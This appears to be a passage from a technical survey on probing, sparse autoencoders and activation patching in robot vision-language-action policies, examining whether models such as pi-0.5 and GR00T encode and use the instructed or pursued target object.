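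The inspector first chooses where to record the latents. In GR00T N1.7, the natural place is the backbone's output. Pi-0.5 has no single handover point, so the inspector has to record at several layers. In both models, the latents should come from the first action chunk, before the arm's position can reveal the target.

Each recorded latent h gets a label, such as the name of the target object. For C possible objects, a linear probe computes

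p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row per object and b is a vector of C offsets. The softmax turns the C scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels more probable, and leaves the policy's own weights alone.

A latent often contains thousands of numbers, while an inspector may have only sixty labelled runs. With more numbers than runs, a linear probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. So only accuracy on runs outside the training set is informative, and how informative it is depends on how those runs differ from the training runs. If the inspector holds out runs at random, the training set may already include the same instruction in the same scene. Holding out scene-target pairs is stricter. For example, the probe might train on soup in scene 1 and milk in scene 2,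 then be tested on milk in scene 1. If the inspector holds out whole scenes, the probe can't have memorised anything about the tables in the test runs.

The inspector should then refit the probe with shuffled labels. If accuracy doesn't fall to chance, there is probably a leak, such as frames from one run appearing in both the training and test sets. It is also useful to train the same kind of probe on the raw input, meaning the word and image-patch vectors before the backbone has processed them. If that probe does equally well, the first probe's accuracy is no evidence that the policy has computed anything.

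### What the probe may have memorised

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a further check. They probed a language model for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They then defined

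selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed accuracy on the real task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity means that one can't tell whether a probe has found the property or exploited something spurious.

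In robot data, the scene is the obvious thing for a probe to memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in language models, where a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicted its label. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. An inspector can apply both controls to scenes. Training a probe on one random object label per scene shows how easily the latents reveal the scene. Training it on real labels shuffled within each scene shows how much accuracy the scene alone can provide. Any additional accuracy with the unshuffled labels must come from information that varies within scenes.

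Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on random word tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation may contain the information needed to learn random labels. Likewise, a robot's latents may encode the scene clearly enough for a probe to learn random labels, and also encode the goal. The inspector should therefore report both accuracies, since a small difference between them doesn't show that the goal is missing.

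### The instructed target and the pursued target

The main risk with these probes is using the instructed target as the label. The policy receives the instruction as input, so a probe will usually recover that target from some of the policy's vectors, whether or not the policy acts on it. Success therefore shows little more than that those vectors still contain information about the instructed target.

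The pursued target is the more informative label, and the inspector can again score it as the object the gripper approaches first. The two labels have to differ in some runs, or a probe for one will work equally well for the other.

Suppose there are ten scenes, each with six objects and a different usual target from training. The inspector asks for each object ten times in each scene, for a total of 600 runs. In 100 of them, the instruction names the usual target, and the arm goes there. In the other 500, the arm goes to the usual target 435 times and to the named object 65 times. The table shows how well an ideal probe would do if the latent encoded only one thing.

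| What the latent encodes | Instructed target, all 600 runs | Pursued target, all 600 runs | Pursued target, 435 runs where the arm ignored the request | Pursued target, 65 runs where it changed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The named object | 100% | 28% | 0% | 100% |
| The scene | 17% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| The pursued target | 28% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing (a guess among six) | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

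A probe that only recognises the scene predicts the pursued target in 89% of runs, because the arm nearly always goes to the scene's usual object. The chance level of one in six is therefore the right baseline for the instructed target but much too low for the pursued target. The 435 runs in which the arm did not follow the request rule out a latent that encodes only the named object. To rule out a latent that encodes only the scene, the inspector also needs the 65 runs in which the arm did not go to the usual object. A run in which the arm went to an object that was neither usual nor named would be evidence against both explanations.

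A probe that has memorised each scene's usual target will also fail when tested on new scenes. This test is hard to run in LIBERO's Object suite because each of the ten objects is the usual target in just one scene. Holding out the soup scene, for example, removes most of the runs in which the arm goes to the soup, so the probe has few examples of that target to learn from. The inspector would need either several scenes that share a usual target or labels that give the target's position instead of its name.

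Randomness in the policy also limits how accurate a probe can be. Suppose a simulated arm starts ten runs from the same image and instruction, and goes to the soup in seven and the milk in three. The backbone's vectors are the same in all ten runs, so no probe on them can be right more than seven times. The difference must come from the decoder's starting noise, and the inspector would have to probe the decoder's activations to predict it.

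### A test of four policies with changed targets

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions given to robot policies and used probes along with several other measurements. They tested pi-0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The test scenes were the ten in LIBERO's Object suite, with six objects in each, and six real tabletop scenes that all used the same six objects. Every instruction was to pick up an object and put it in the basket, and only the object's name changed. The results below are for instructions that named an object other than the original target.

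| Setting | Policy | Approached named object | Completed named task | Approached original target | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | pi-0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | pi-0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
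| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

All four policies behaved much like a policy that relies only on the scene, and training on video prediction didn't prevent this in the two world-action models. Every object was visible and within reach, and in LIBERO the policies had handled each of them in training.

The policies did respond to language, though. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, pi-0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite. Replacing object names with random nouns lowered success less, to 96.6% on Object and 81.5% on Goal. But their list of 45 replaceable words omits "milk", "ketchup", "soup" and "stove", so many important names probably stayed in the instructions. The random sentences are the better test, although success may have fallen only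 because strange sentences disrupt the network.

### Reading actions from the middle of the network

To see where instructions affect the action computation, Jiang and colleagues used what they call an action lens. They took the layer that normally turns the decoder's final activations into actions and applied it to activations from earlier layers. They did this at each layer and each flow-matching step, under both the original instruction and a changed one, with the same images and starting noise. With A for the actions read out in this way, the effect of a changed instruction is the mean squared difference

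D = (1/n) Σ (A_changed − A_original)²

where the sum runs over all n numbers in the action chunk.

In all four models, random sentences generally changed the readout most, naming another visible object changed it less, and naming an absent object changed it least. So the instruction reaches the action computation. The differences also tended to grow over the flow-matching steps, but some growth is expected because each step starts from the action sequence that the previous step produced for that instruction.

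This measure does not capture direction. If the original instruction moves the gripper 2 cm to the left, a changed instruction that moves it 1 cm or 3 cm to the left gives the same D, even if the newly named object is on the right. An inspector could instead measure how much of the change is towards the named object. The evidence is also weak, since the comparison used one successful run per model, and the output layer was trained to read only the final activations.

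### What the probes established

For the probes, Jiang and colleagues recorded pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on all 60 scene-target pairs in LIBERO and all 36 on the real robot. At each layer they studied, they averaged the vectors at the instruction's tokens into one vector per pair. They then fitted linear probes by ridge regression, which minimises

‖XW + 1bᵀ − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of X is one averaged vector, and the matching row of Y has a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The column of ones, written 1, adds the same offsets b to every row. The second term penalizes large weights, and cross-validation on the training data determined its strength λ.

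One set of probes predicted the object named in the current instruction, and another predicted the scene. Both sets had nearly perfect accuracy on held-out samples, in both models, in simulation and on the real robot. Accuracy for the named object was essentially perfect before and after fine-tuning.

The behavioural tests left open whether the object's name was lost, unused or overruled. These results rule out only the first.

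They establish little beyond that. LIBERO's Object suite has only ten instructions in this experiment, one for each object, so the average of the incoming word vectors takes only ten values. A linear probe could almost certainly separate those ten points before the policy had processed anything. The perfect accuracy before fine-tuning also suggests this, since the models had not yet learned these tasks. Jiang and colleagues report no probe on the raw input, no control task and no test on held-out scenes.

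Their probes also predict the instructed target rather than the one the robot pursues. The scene probe comes closer to predicting the robot's behaviour. In the simulated trials with changed targets, anyone who knew the scene and its usual target could predict where pi-0.5 would go 86.5% of the time, and where GR00T N1.7 would go 96.5% of the time. Such predictions don't require an internal code for the pursued target, so the scene probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the policy has one either. The researchers claim only that the information is accessible, and say the probes don't show that the policy uses it or links the name to the right object in the image.

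### How much the instruction contributes through attention

Jiang and colleagues next estimated how much each input token contributes to the action tokens through attention. For action token i and input token j, they added up the vectors that j passes to i across all layers and attention heads. If eᵢⱼ is the total, token j's share is

sᵢⱼ = ‖eᵢⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖eᵢₖ‖

In pi-0.5, the instruction's tokens together had a share of 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 (a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots), and 9.7% on the real robot. In GR00T N1.7, their share was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0, and 13.5% on the real robot.

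The researchers call these contributions weak, but that depends on the comparison. If an instruction has 12 tokens and the images have 500, about 2% of the tokens provide roughly a quarter of the total on LIBERO. A small contribution can also be enough to choose between two objects. The shares don't match the behavioural results closely. Random sentences cut pi-0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO's Object suite and RoboTwin, although the instruction's share was around fifteen times larger on LIBERO. One reason may be that image tokens can already contain information from the instruction by the time the action tokens use them, and this method would credit that information to the image.

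In one pi-0.5 example, when the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the target's word tokens still attended to the tomato sauce in the image, and the arm picked that up. This suggests that the model had not linked the new name to its object, but it is only one case.

### From objects to scenes

Fine-tuning changed how the instruction vectors were arranged. Jiang and colleagues plotted pi-0.5's 60 averaged vectors with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when reducing high-dimensional data to two dimensions. Before fine-tuning, vectors for the same object formed clusters at all four layers shown. Afterwards, they still clustered by object at layer 1, but at layers 6 and 13 they clustered mainly by scene. At layer 18, the points were more scattered, with some grouping by object remaining.

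To put numbers on this, they broke the vectors from before and after fine-tuning into the same 12 components, each with its own level of activity for every scene-target pair. For each component, they measured how much of the variance in activity the scene explains (R²_S), how much the target explains (R²_T), and how much both explain together (R²_ST). The variance that only one of them explains is then

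U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T
U_target = R²_ST − R²_S

At every analysed layer from layer 2 onward, all 12 components moved towards more scene-only variance and less target-only variance. The same kind of shift is reported in GR00T N1.7.

A linear probe can read the target perfectly even when the target accounts for little of the latent's variance. Suppose a latent has two coordinates. The first is +1 for soup and −1 for milk, and the second is +1 or −1 depending on the scene, so each accounts for half of the variance. If fine-tuning stretches the scene coordinate to ±10, the target accounts for only about 1% of the variance, but a linear probe can still read it without error from the first coordinate.

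The shift fits the policies' preference for each scene's usual object, though the researchers don't claim that it causes that preference. Their model adds a scene effect to a target effect, but the position of a named object, such as the milk, depends on the combination of scene and target. A code for that position would mostly end up in the unexplained remainder, 1 − R²_ST, so the analysis can't show whether fine-tuning also taught the backbone to find the named object. A probe for the object's position, tested within scenes as in the MolmoBot study, would test this more directly.

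### Earlier probes of OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) probed all 33 hidden states of OpenVLA (the embedding layer and the 32 layers above it) on LIBERO's Spatial suite. The probes predicted relations between objects, whether the robot had grasped something, and which object it should move towards. Accuracy exceeded 90% at most layers. The team fed the predictions live into a symbolic reasoning system, which could detect contradictions such as a bowl being both on the plate and in the drawer.

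The "should move towards" label can't distinguish the instructed target from the pursued one, because Lu and colleagues kept only successful runs, five for each of ten tasks, in which the two were always the same. The robot always picked up one of two black bowls and put it on the plate, so the label switched from bowl to plate at about the moment of the grasp, and a probe that detected the grasp would get much of it right. The 90% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because they kept any label that was true in 1% to 99% of frames and didn't balance the data. A probe that always output "no" would score 95% on a label that was true in 5% of frames. They acknowledge that the lack of variety made the probes' task much easier.

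Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether OpenVLA's activations encode how the scene will change. Their probes used the activations to predict the difference between the current image embedding and the one K steps later. The best probes explained 9–18% of the variance one step ahead and 52–67% at 30 steps, depending on the suite. They outperformed probes on the raw embeddings, and the shuffled-label tests showed no predictive power.

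Molinari and colleagues compare the activations with the raw input, as a study of goal probes would also need to do. They interpret the activations' advantage as evidence of a world model, but the activations might instead do better because they also contain the instruction, which helps to predict what the robot will do next. The result does not identify a goal under either interpretation, because the predicted change combines the robot's movement with everything else in the image. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does not identify a goal either, since its analysis keeps the instruction fixed and concerns the physical state.

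### What averaging over tokens can hide

The ETH Robotics Club (ETHRC) has recorded the vectors that pass from backbone to decoder in the GR00T N1.6 model. ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6* examines whether these vectors group by task or by scene. So far, it reports an exploratory comparison on one task, picking up a Coke can, in 20 runs from the same starting arrangement. The robot succeeded in 17 runs.

Each call to the backbone produced 107 latent vectors of 2,048 numbers, which the club averaged into one. It then compared the averaged latents and the action chunks between pairs of calls by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarities ranged from −0.55 to 1.0 for the action chunks and from 0.55 to 1.0 for the averaged latents, and the correlation between the two sets of similarities was only 0.16. Because the goal never changed,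 these numbers can't show whether the interface encodes it. The club plans to record four tasks in several scenes, which could show whether it does.

Averaging would be a problem for that test too. Suppose 106 of the 107 vectors are identical under two instructions, and only the vector for the object's name changes, to one at right angles to all the others and of the same length. The cosine similarity at that token is 0. After averaging, it is

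106² / (106² + 1) ≈ 0.9999

Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the instruction makes no difference. A linear probe can do better than a similarity score because it can learn to weight the small part that changes, but averaging still mixes in variation from 106 irrelevant tokens. Keeping the tokens separate is safer, or at least averaging words and image patches separately. Similarity scores are more informative alongside edits to the latents, which show whether a small difference affects the decoder's output.

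### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the inspector has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels at first. It learns a large collection of directions, called features, and describes each latent as a combination of a few of them. The encoder computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the latent as x̂ = b_dec + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises

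‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The training loss for a sparse autoencoder has one term that rewards accurate reconstruction and another that rewards using few features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, and notes that the autoencoder's list of features may be incomplete.

Researchers label the features afterwards by working out what each one responds to. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to do this for OpenVLA, pi-0.5 and a third VLA. It assigns names from a list of concepts written in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature kept its name only if, in held-out runs, the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, and the feature was active for enough of the concept's occurrences. For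 OpenVLA, the held-out runs included a task the autoencoder was not trained on. Features passed this test there, but no individual neuron did, and no feature from an untrained copy of the network did.

The features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on how it handles tokens. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a frame before training their autoencoder, and classed at most one feature in ten as general. Most of the others were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues encoded each token separately and found many features that remained valid in new runs. Grant and colleagues also found that autoencoders have to process tokens separately to preserve a policy's actions.

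None of this work has yet produced a goal feature. Ahmed and colleagues' concepts cover movement, contact and grasping, but not which of several objects the robot is pursuing. An inspector could add "pursuing the soup" to the list, but would have the same problem as with an ordinary probe. If the arm goes to the soup only in scene 3, a feature that detects scene 3 will pass the test. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features into those tied to particular episodes or objects, those that respond to the current situation, and those that predict later states or actions across many episodes. A usable goal feature should belong to the predictive group, because it must be active before the reach begins.

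The training objective may also make a goal feature harder to find. Most of the tokens in a frame are image patches, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the frame well without a feature for something that affects only a few word tokens. Such a feature improves reconstruction even less if fine-tuning reduces the target's share of the variance, as it did in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against expecting perfectly separated features, because a policy can succeed without a general understanding of its task. An autoencoder's failure to find a goal feature is therefore weak evidence that the policy doesn't encode the goal. An inspector who already knows which goal to look for should also fit an ordinary probe.

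Editing a feature may not have the effect its name suggests, even when the name has been well tested. Ahmed and colleagues held single features at high values while the policy ran. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In pi-0.5, raising a feature named for movement along +x cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while raising random features gave 48%. They attribute the reversal to the way pi-0.5 encodes its decisions, because directions from supervised probes had the same problem. The reversal resembles MolmoBot's response to a false wrist angle, but they didn't test whether the cause is the same.

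## Replacing latents to see which goal the robot pursues

An inspector can test whether the action decoder uses the information that probes recover by replacing the latent while the robot is working and watching where the arm goes. Probes can't show this. When the replacement comes from another run of the same network, researchers call the method activation patching. Grant and colleagues extended it to whole episodes in five VLAs and included ACT, a small policy that takes no instruction, as a control.

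### Writing task A into task B

The procedure starts with a successful run of task A in scene A. At every time step t, the researchers record the activations H of the chosen layers ℓ. They then put the robot in scene B with the instruction for task B, and overwrite the live activations with the recorded ones:

H_B(ℓ, t) ← H_A(ℓ, t)

The main experiment on pi-0.5 replaced the output of the last two of the decoder's 18 layers at all 50 action positions. The camera images and the instruction still came from task B.

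Grant and colleagues reason that a policy with a concept of its task would use scene B to find the target, whereas a policy that replays coordinates would repeat its path from scene A. To score this, they compare each action under injection, a, with the actions a_A and a_B from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

If the cosine similarity is 0.8 with task A and 0.3 with task B, Δ is 0.5 and the step counts towards task A. Differences of at most 0.05 in either direction are ties, and the main override rate leaves them out:

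override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05)

The second rate in the table below includes the ties, but it does not use the same measure of movement for every model.

| Policy | Episodes | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% (action direction) | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% (action direction) | 5.0% |
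| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% (gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% (one verdict per episode) | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (gripper velocity) | 0.0% |

How ties are counted hardly affects pi-0.5's figure, and SmolVLA's scoring method has no ties. For X-VLA, 60% of the steps were ties, so the 99.8% describes only the other 40%. Including ties lowers its rate by action direction to 39.5%. GR00T N1.5's rate fell from 57.0% to 6.7% when the researchers compared gripper velocities instead of actions, so it is hard to say whether the injection redirected the robot.

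SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two different experiments. Injecting into its decoder gave 78.6%, and injecting into its backbone gave 25.6%. The 78.6% is therefore the figure to compare with pi-0.5's 99.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its alternating attention layers, but the injection was also weaker. They couldn't replace a layer's whole output in SmolVLA's code, so they replaced only what one component of the layer adds to the residual stream.

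For pi-0.5, comparing the shape of whole paths gives a somewhat lower figure than comparing the direction of each action. The researchers compared paths using dynamic time warping, which allows one path to run faster or slower than the other. By this measure, 87.0% of 338 injected paths were closer to task A than to task B. On the Long suite, only 45.8% of 24 paths were closer to task A, perhaps because injection often cut those runs short.

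ACT was of little use as a control. Injection at the chosen point left its actions bit-for-bit identical, so its 0% override doesn't show whether a policy without language replays paths.

### Ruling out mere disruption

Overwriting activations could break the policy, and a broken policy would also fail at task B. To check for this, Grant and colleagues injected a vector with the same length as the recorded one but a random direction. With pi-0.5, the movement was closer to task A than to task B in half of 50 episodes, and in 45.5% of 200 episodes when they repeated the test. This is consistent with chance, since a movement unrelated to both tasks should be closer to each about equally often. Without an injection, the movement was closer to task A in about 2% of episodes.

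The random vector is a good control for pi-0.5 and shows that the content of the recorded activations matters. The researchers don't report this control for the other models' override rates. If chance is also near 50% for those models, GR00T's 57.0% is only slightly above it.

They also shuffled the recorded time steps. In each of three versions of pi-0.5 fine-tuned on different amounts of data, correctly ordered activations overrode task B in all 54 episodes, and shuffled ones did so in 70% to 83%. A shuffled recording can't reproduce a path faithfully, so the score must give some credit for moving in task A's general direction.

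A partial injection blends the live and recorded activations:

h = (1 − α)h_live + αh_A

At α = 0.25, four of 35 episodes followed task A, and the number that succeeded at task B fell from 34 to 19. At α = 0.5, 34 of 35 followed task A. The change is steep but not all-or-nothing, so the researchers describe the injected activations as a graded bias.

### Trials on a real arm

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned pi-0.5 on seven tabletop tasks for a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, using 335 demonstrations. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They then recorded its latents during two of the tasks, stacking a gray block on a blue one and putting a plush toy in a bowl, and injected the latents from each task into the other.

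| Condition | Blocks recording, toy instruction | Toy recording, blocks instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 26/26 did the recorded task | 18/26 did the recorded task |
| No injection | 0/24 | 0/25 |
| Random direction, same length | 0/25 | 1/23 |

In the eight trials where the arm didn't follow the toy recording to the end, it still reached for the toy first and changed course only after failing to grasp it.

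The researchers then moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 cm and injected the recording again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper there, usually on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong order. Without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

### Why this replay was bound to happen

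Grant and colleagues conclude that pi-0.5 has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning computations that repeat a path through fixed points in the workspace. The high override rate and the displaced-object trials don't establish this, because the injection leaves nothing from scene B that could change the path.

The arithmetic of flow matching shows why. If ε is the starting noise and v̄ the average of the ten predicted velocities, the final action is

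a = ε + v̄

Only the output layer comes after the last of the decoder's 18 layers. If the recorded activations replace that layer's output at every action position and in every step, the velocities are those of the recorded run, v̄_A. The result is

a = ε_B + v̄_A = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

So the action is the recorded one plus a difference in noise. Grant and colleagues give the same formula and confirm that reusing the original noise reproduces the recorded action exactly. They reused the noise on the real arm but not in the simulated trials, where two new draws of noise produced errors of 2.18 and 3.73 in an action of length 1.03.

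Even if the backbone had represented the milk perfectly and the first 16 decoder layers had computed a correct reach for it, neither would have affected the robot's movements. The same injection would override a policy that could find soup in any kitchen, because even that policy has to turn its goal into particular movements by the last layer. This also explains why the override was near-perfect after fine-tuning on anywhere from 168 to 1,693 demonstrations, so that result can't show that more data leaves the policy's use of coordinates unchanged.

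The displaced-object trials support this reading. Without injection, the policy reached for the moved object, so it was the injected recording that kept the arm going to the old position. To learn how a policy finds its target, an inspector has to leave the live images and most of the network's computation in place.

The policies' ordinary behaviour is better evidence that they move to remembered places. When Grant and colleagues changed only the object's name in the instruction, the gripper's final position did not differ significantly. In 220 runs on the Object suite, the name explained about 6% of the variation in that position.

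### Missing and negated instructions

Grant and colleagues also tested how much each policy depends on its instruction. When the instruction was empty, pi-0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on the Goal suite and from 91.0% to 31.6% on Object. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of runs, while SmolVLA failed all 500. SmolVLA may have needed some familiar text to function at all, since it also failed when the instruction was a single irrelevant word.

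When told not to do a task, pi-0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal instruction. Together with the results of the name changes, this suggests that pi-0.5 often needs a familiar instruction to start but makes little use of the instruction's meaning.

Information about the prompt does reach the network's later layers. A linear probe there classified the kind of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with more than 99% accuracy in every model that takes language. This result is too weak to support Grant and colleagues' interpretation that the policy's understanding of the instruction is intact and the problem lies further on, in the action pathway. A probe can distinguish an empty prompt from a full sentence even if the layers don't encode what the sentence refers to.

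### A goal in the backbone and a path in the decoder

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the decoder holds the coordinates. In pi-0.5, a probe identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the backbone's best layer and 62.6% from the decoder's last layer. The gap is smaller when the layers are matched, at 68.9% and 62.6% for the last layers and 76.4% and 66.4% for the best layers. Another linear method separated four tasks with 71.9% accuracy from the decoder's last layer. The decoder therefore also carries information about the goal, although this may only reflect the movement it is about to produce.

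A small experiment tried to separate the goal from the movement. The researchers found the 20 of the decoder's 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished the goals, and replaced only those with values from another task. The robot usually still completed its own task. Replacing 15 dimensions linked to movement had equally little effect. The 20 dimensions may not control the choice of goal, but the experiment can't establish this because neither edit changed much.

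The backbone edits are more convincing. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes that allowed several tasks. They then tried to restore one task by editing only the positions that the instruction normally occupies. The simplest edit averages the difference between the activations under the true instruction and under the filler, scales it to a unit vector u, and adds it at each position i:

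hᵢ ← hᵢ + ρ‖hᵢ‖u

where ρ sets the strength. One such vector at layer 2 of pi-0.5's backbone was enough to restore the task in 113 of 150 runs. Other models needed a separate vector for each position.

| Policy | Filler alone | True instruction | Filler with edit | Random edit | Another task's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 12/150 | 139/150 | 113/150 | 6/150 | 2/150 |
| SmolVLA | 0/50 | 46/50 | 26/50 | 0/150 | 1/150 |
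| X-VLA | 2/90 | 86/90 | 50/90 | 3/90 | 0/90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3/100 | 91/100 | 93/100 | 10/100 | 0/100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6/30 | 30/30 | 8/30 | 6/30 | 0/30 |

Replacing the activations at those positions, instead of adding a vector to them, raised the result to 137 of 150 in pi-0.5 and 44 of 50 in SmolVLA. So in four of the five models, the backbone contains something that selects the task, and it can be set by editing the activations.

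It is less clear whether the edited activations carry a goal. At layer 2 the activations have changed little from the word vectors, so the edit may just put the missing instruction back. The researchers also computed each edit in the same scene where they used it, so an edit that selects an object would have the same effect as one that selects a place. No edit had to override a different instruction. The last column counts successes at the original task, so it doesn't show whether the arm went to the other task's target, which would have been the most informative result.

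### Whether the two modules mean the same thing

If the proposal is right, the backbone's vector for soup would only cue a path stored in the decoder, as in the instruction shortcut. The backbone and decoder then wouldn't share a goal in the sense an inspector needs.

Results from SmolVLA give some support for such a division. Injecting latents into its decoder sent the arm to the wrong places, while injecting them into its backbone mostly made the arm stall until time ran out. Grant and colleagues derive a rule for diagnosing failures from this: a confident movement to the wrong place points to the decoder, and a failure to commit to a movement points to the backbone. The rule seems unreliable for ordinary failures, because a policy that relies on a scene shortcut also moves confidently to the wrong object, and the shortcut could be in either module.

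*DeRail* (2026) reports that in pi-0.5, the backbone's vectors still distinguished four tasks when the gripper was close to a bottle, but the decoder's vectors and the first actions it produced had become harder to tell apart. This is also consistent with a goal that weakens before it reaches the motors. But if some of the tasks began with the same grasp, their actions near the bottle should be similar anyway.

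The claim that the decoder holds fixed coordinates is harder to defend. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested an intact pi-0.5 on LIBERO's Object suite. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, the policy detected the change and followed it. When they swapped the target with another object, the policy often went to the object now in the target's usual place. In all nine runs that combined the two changes, the arm tracked the shifted object in the target's usual place instead of the object named in the instruction.

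These policies chose roughly where to reach from memory and used the camera to correct the last few centimetres, rather than replaying a fixed path or finding the named object. Chen et al. and Grant et al. got different results for moved objects because the injection stopped the camera from guiding the arm, whereas the intact policy could still use the camera.

### Swapping what the decoder reads

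Editing a latent at the interface can show how the decoder uses it without dictating the decoder's output. In pi-0.5, the decoder reads keys and values that the backbone computes from the images and the instruction. Chen and colleagues call these keys and values the prefix. They replaced the whole prefix with one computed from another task's opening image and instruction, and kept the replacement for the entire run.

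The experiment covered all 50 ordered pairs of Object tasks in which the second task's target was also in the first task's scene, with four runs per pair. The arm ended closer to the second target in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the 200 control runs that kept the original task's prefix. An equivalent swap in GR00T N1.7 had the same effect in 121 of 200 runs. In both models, success at the original task fell from 200 of 200 runs to zero, but neither model completed the new task in any run.

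The swap redirects the arm, but the researchers point out that it also changes the image and removes the live view. Without the live view, the decoder could reach the second object only if that object happened to be close to its position in the stored image or the training data. So missing the object isn't evidence that the decoder had no goal, and reaching it may show only that the decoder used a location from one of those sources.

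A second experiment kept the image the same and changed only the instruction from which the backbone computed its last-layer keys and values. The resulting change in the action had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the path for the swapped-in task and 0.18 with the paths for other tasks. This is cleaner evidence that information about the instruction at the interface influences the direction of movement. Each test covered only one action chunk, so the experiment can't show where the arm would have ended up.

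Chen and colleagues also found a sign that the prefix can reveal which task the robot is pursuing when that task differs from the one requested. They took 45 runs on the Goal suite in which a changed instruction had made pi-0.5 carry out one of its training tasks instead of the requested task. For each run, they computed ten prefixes from the same image, one for each training instruction, and ranked them by similarity to the prefix the policy had used. The task the robot carried out came first in 34 runs and in the top three in 43. When they compared only the words of the instructions, it came first in 22.

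The latents predicted a wrong choice better than the text did, which is close to what a supervisor would want. But the researchers selected these runs because the robot had switched to another known task. A monitor would also have to work when the robot follows its instructions or does something that matches no training task.

### Blending two instructions

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) edited pi-0's activations at the positions of the instruction's words. For each task, Li averaged the activations at these positions over all time steps of 20 demonstrations, separately for every layer, and called the result the task's text latent. Adding this latent to the activations when the instruction was blank raised success from 28% to 94% on Object, from 16% to 82% on Goal, and from 23% to 81% on Spatial.

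Li then combined two tasks. Suppose the robot has learned to put cream cheese in a bowl, and to put the bowl on a cabinet, but not to put the cheese on the cabinet. Let T₁ and T₂ be the text latents of the two known tasks. As α rises from 0 to 1 over the run, the method adds the first and subtracts the second, then gradually reverses them. The formula simplifies to

h ← h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

This pushes the activations fully towards the first task at the start, adds nothing halfway through, and pushes them fully towards the second task by the end.

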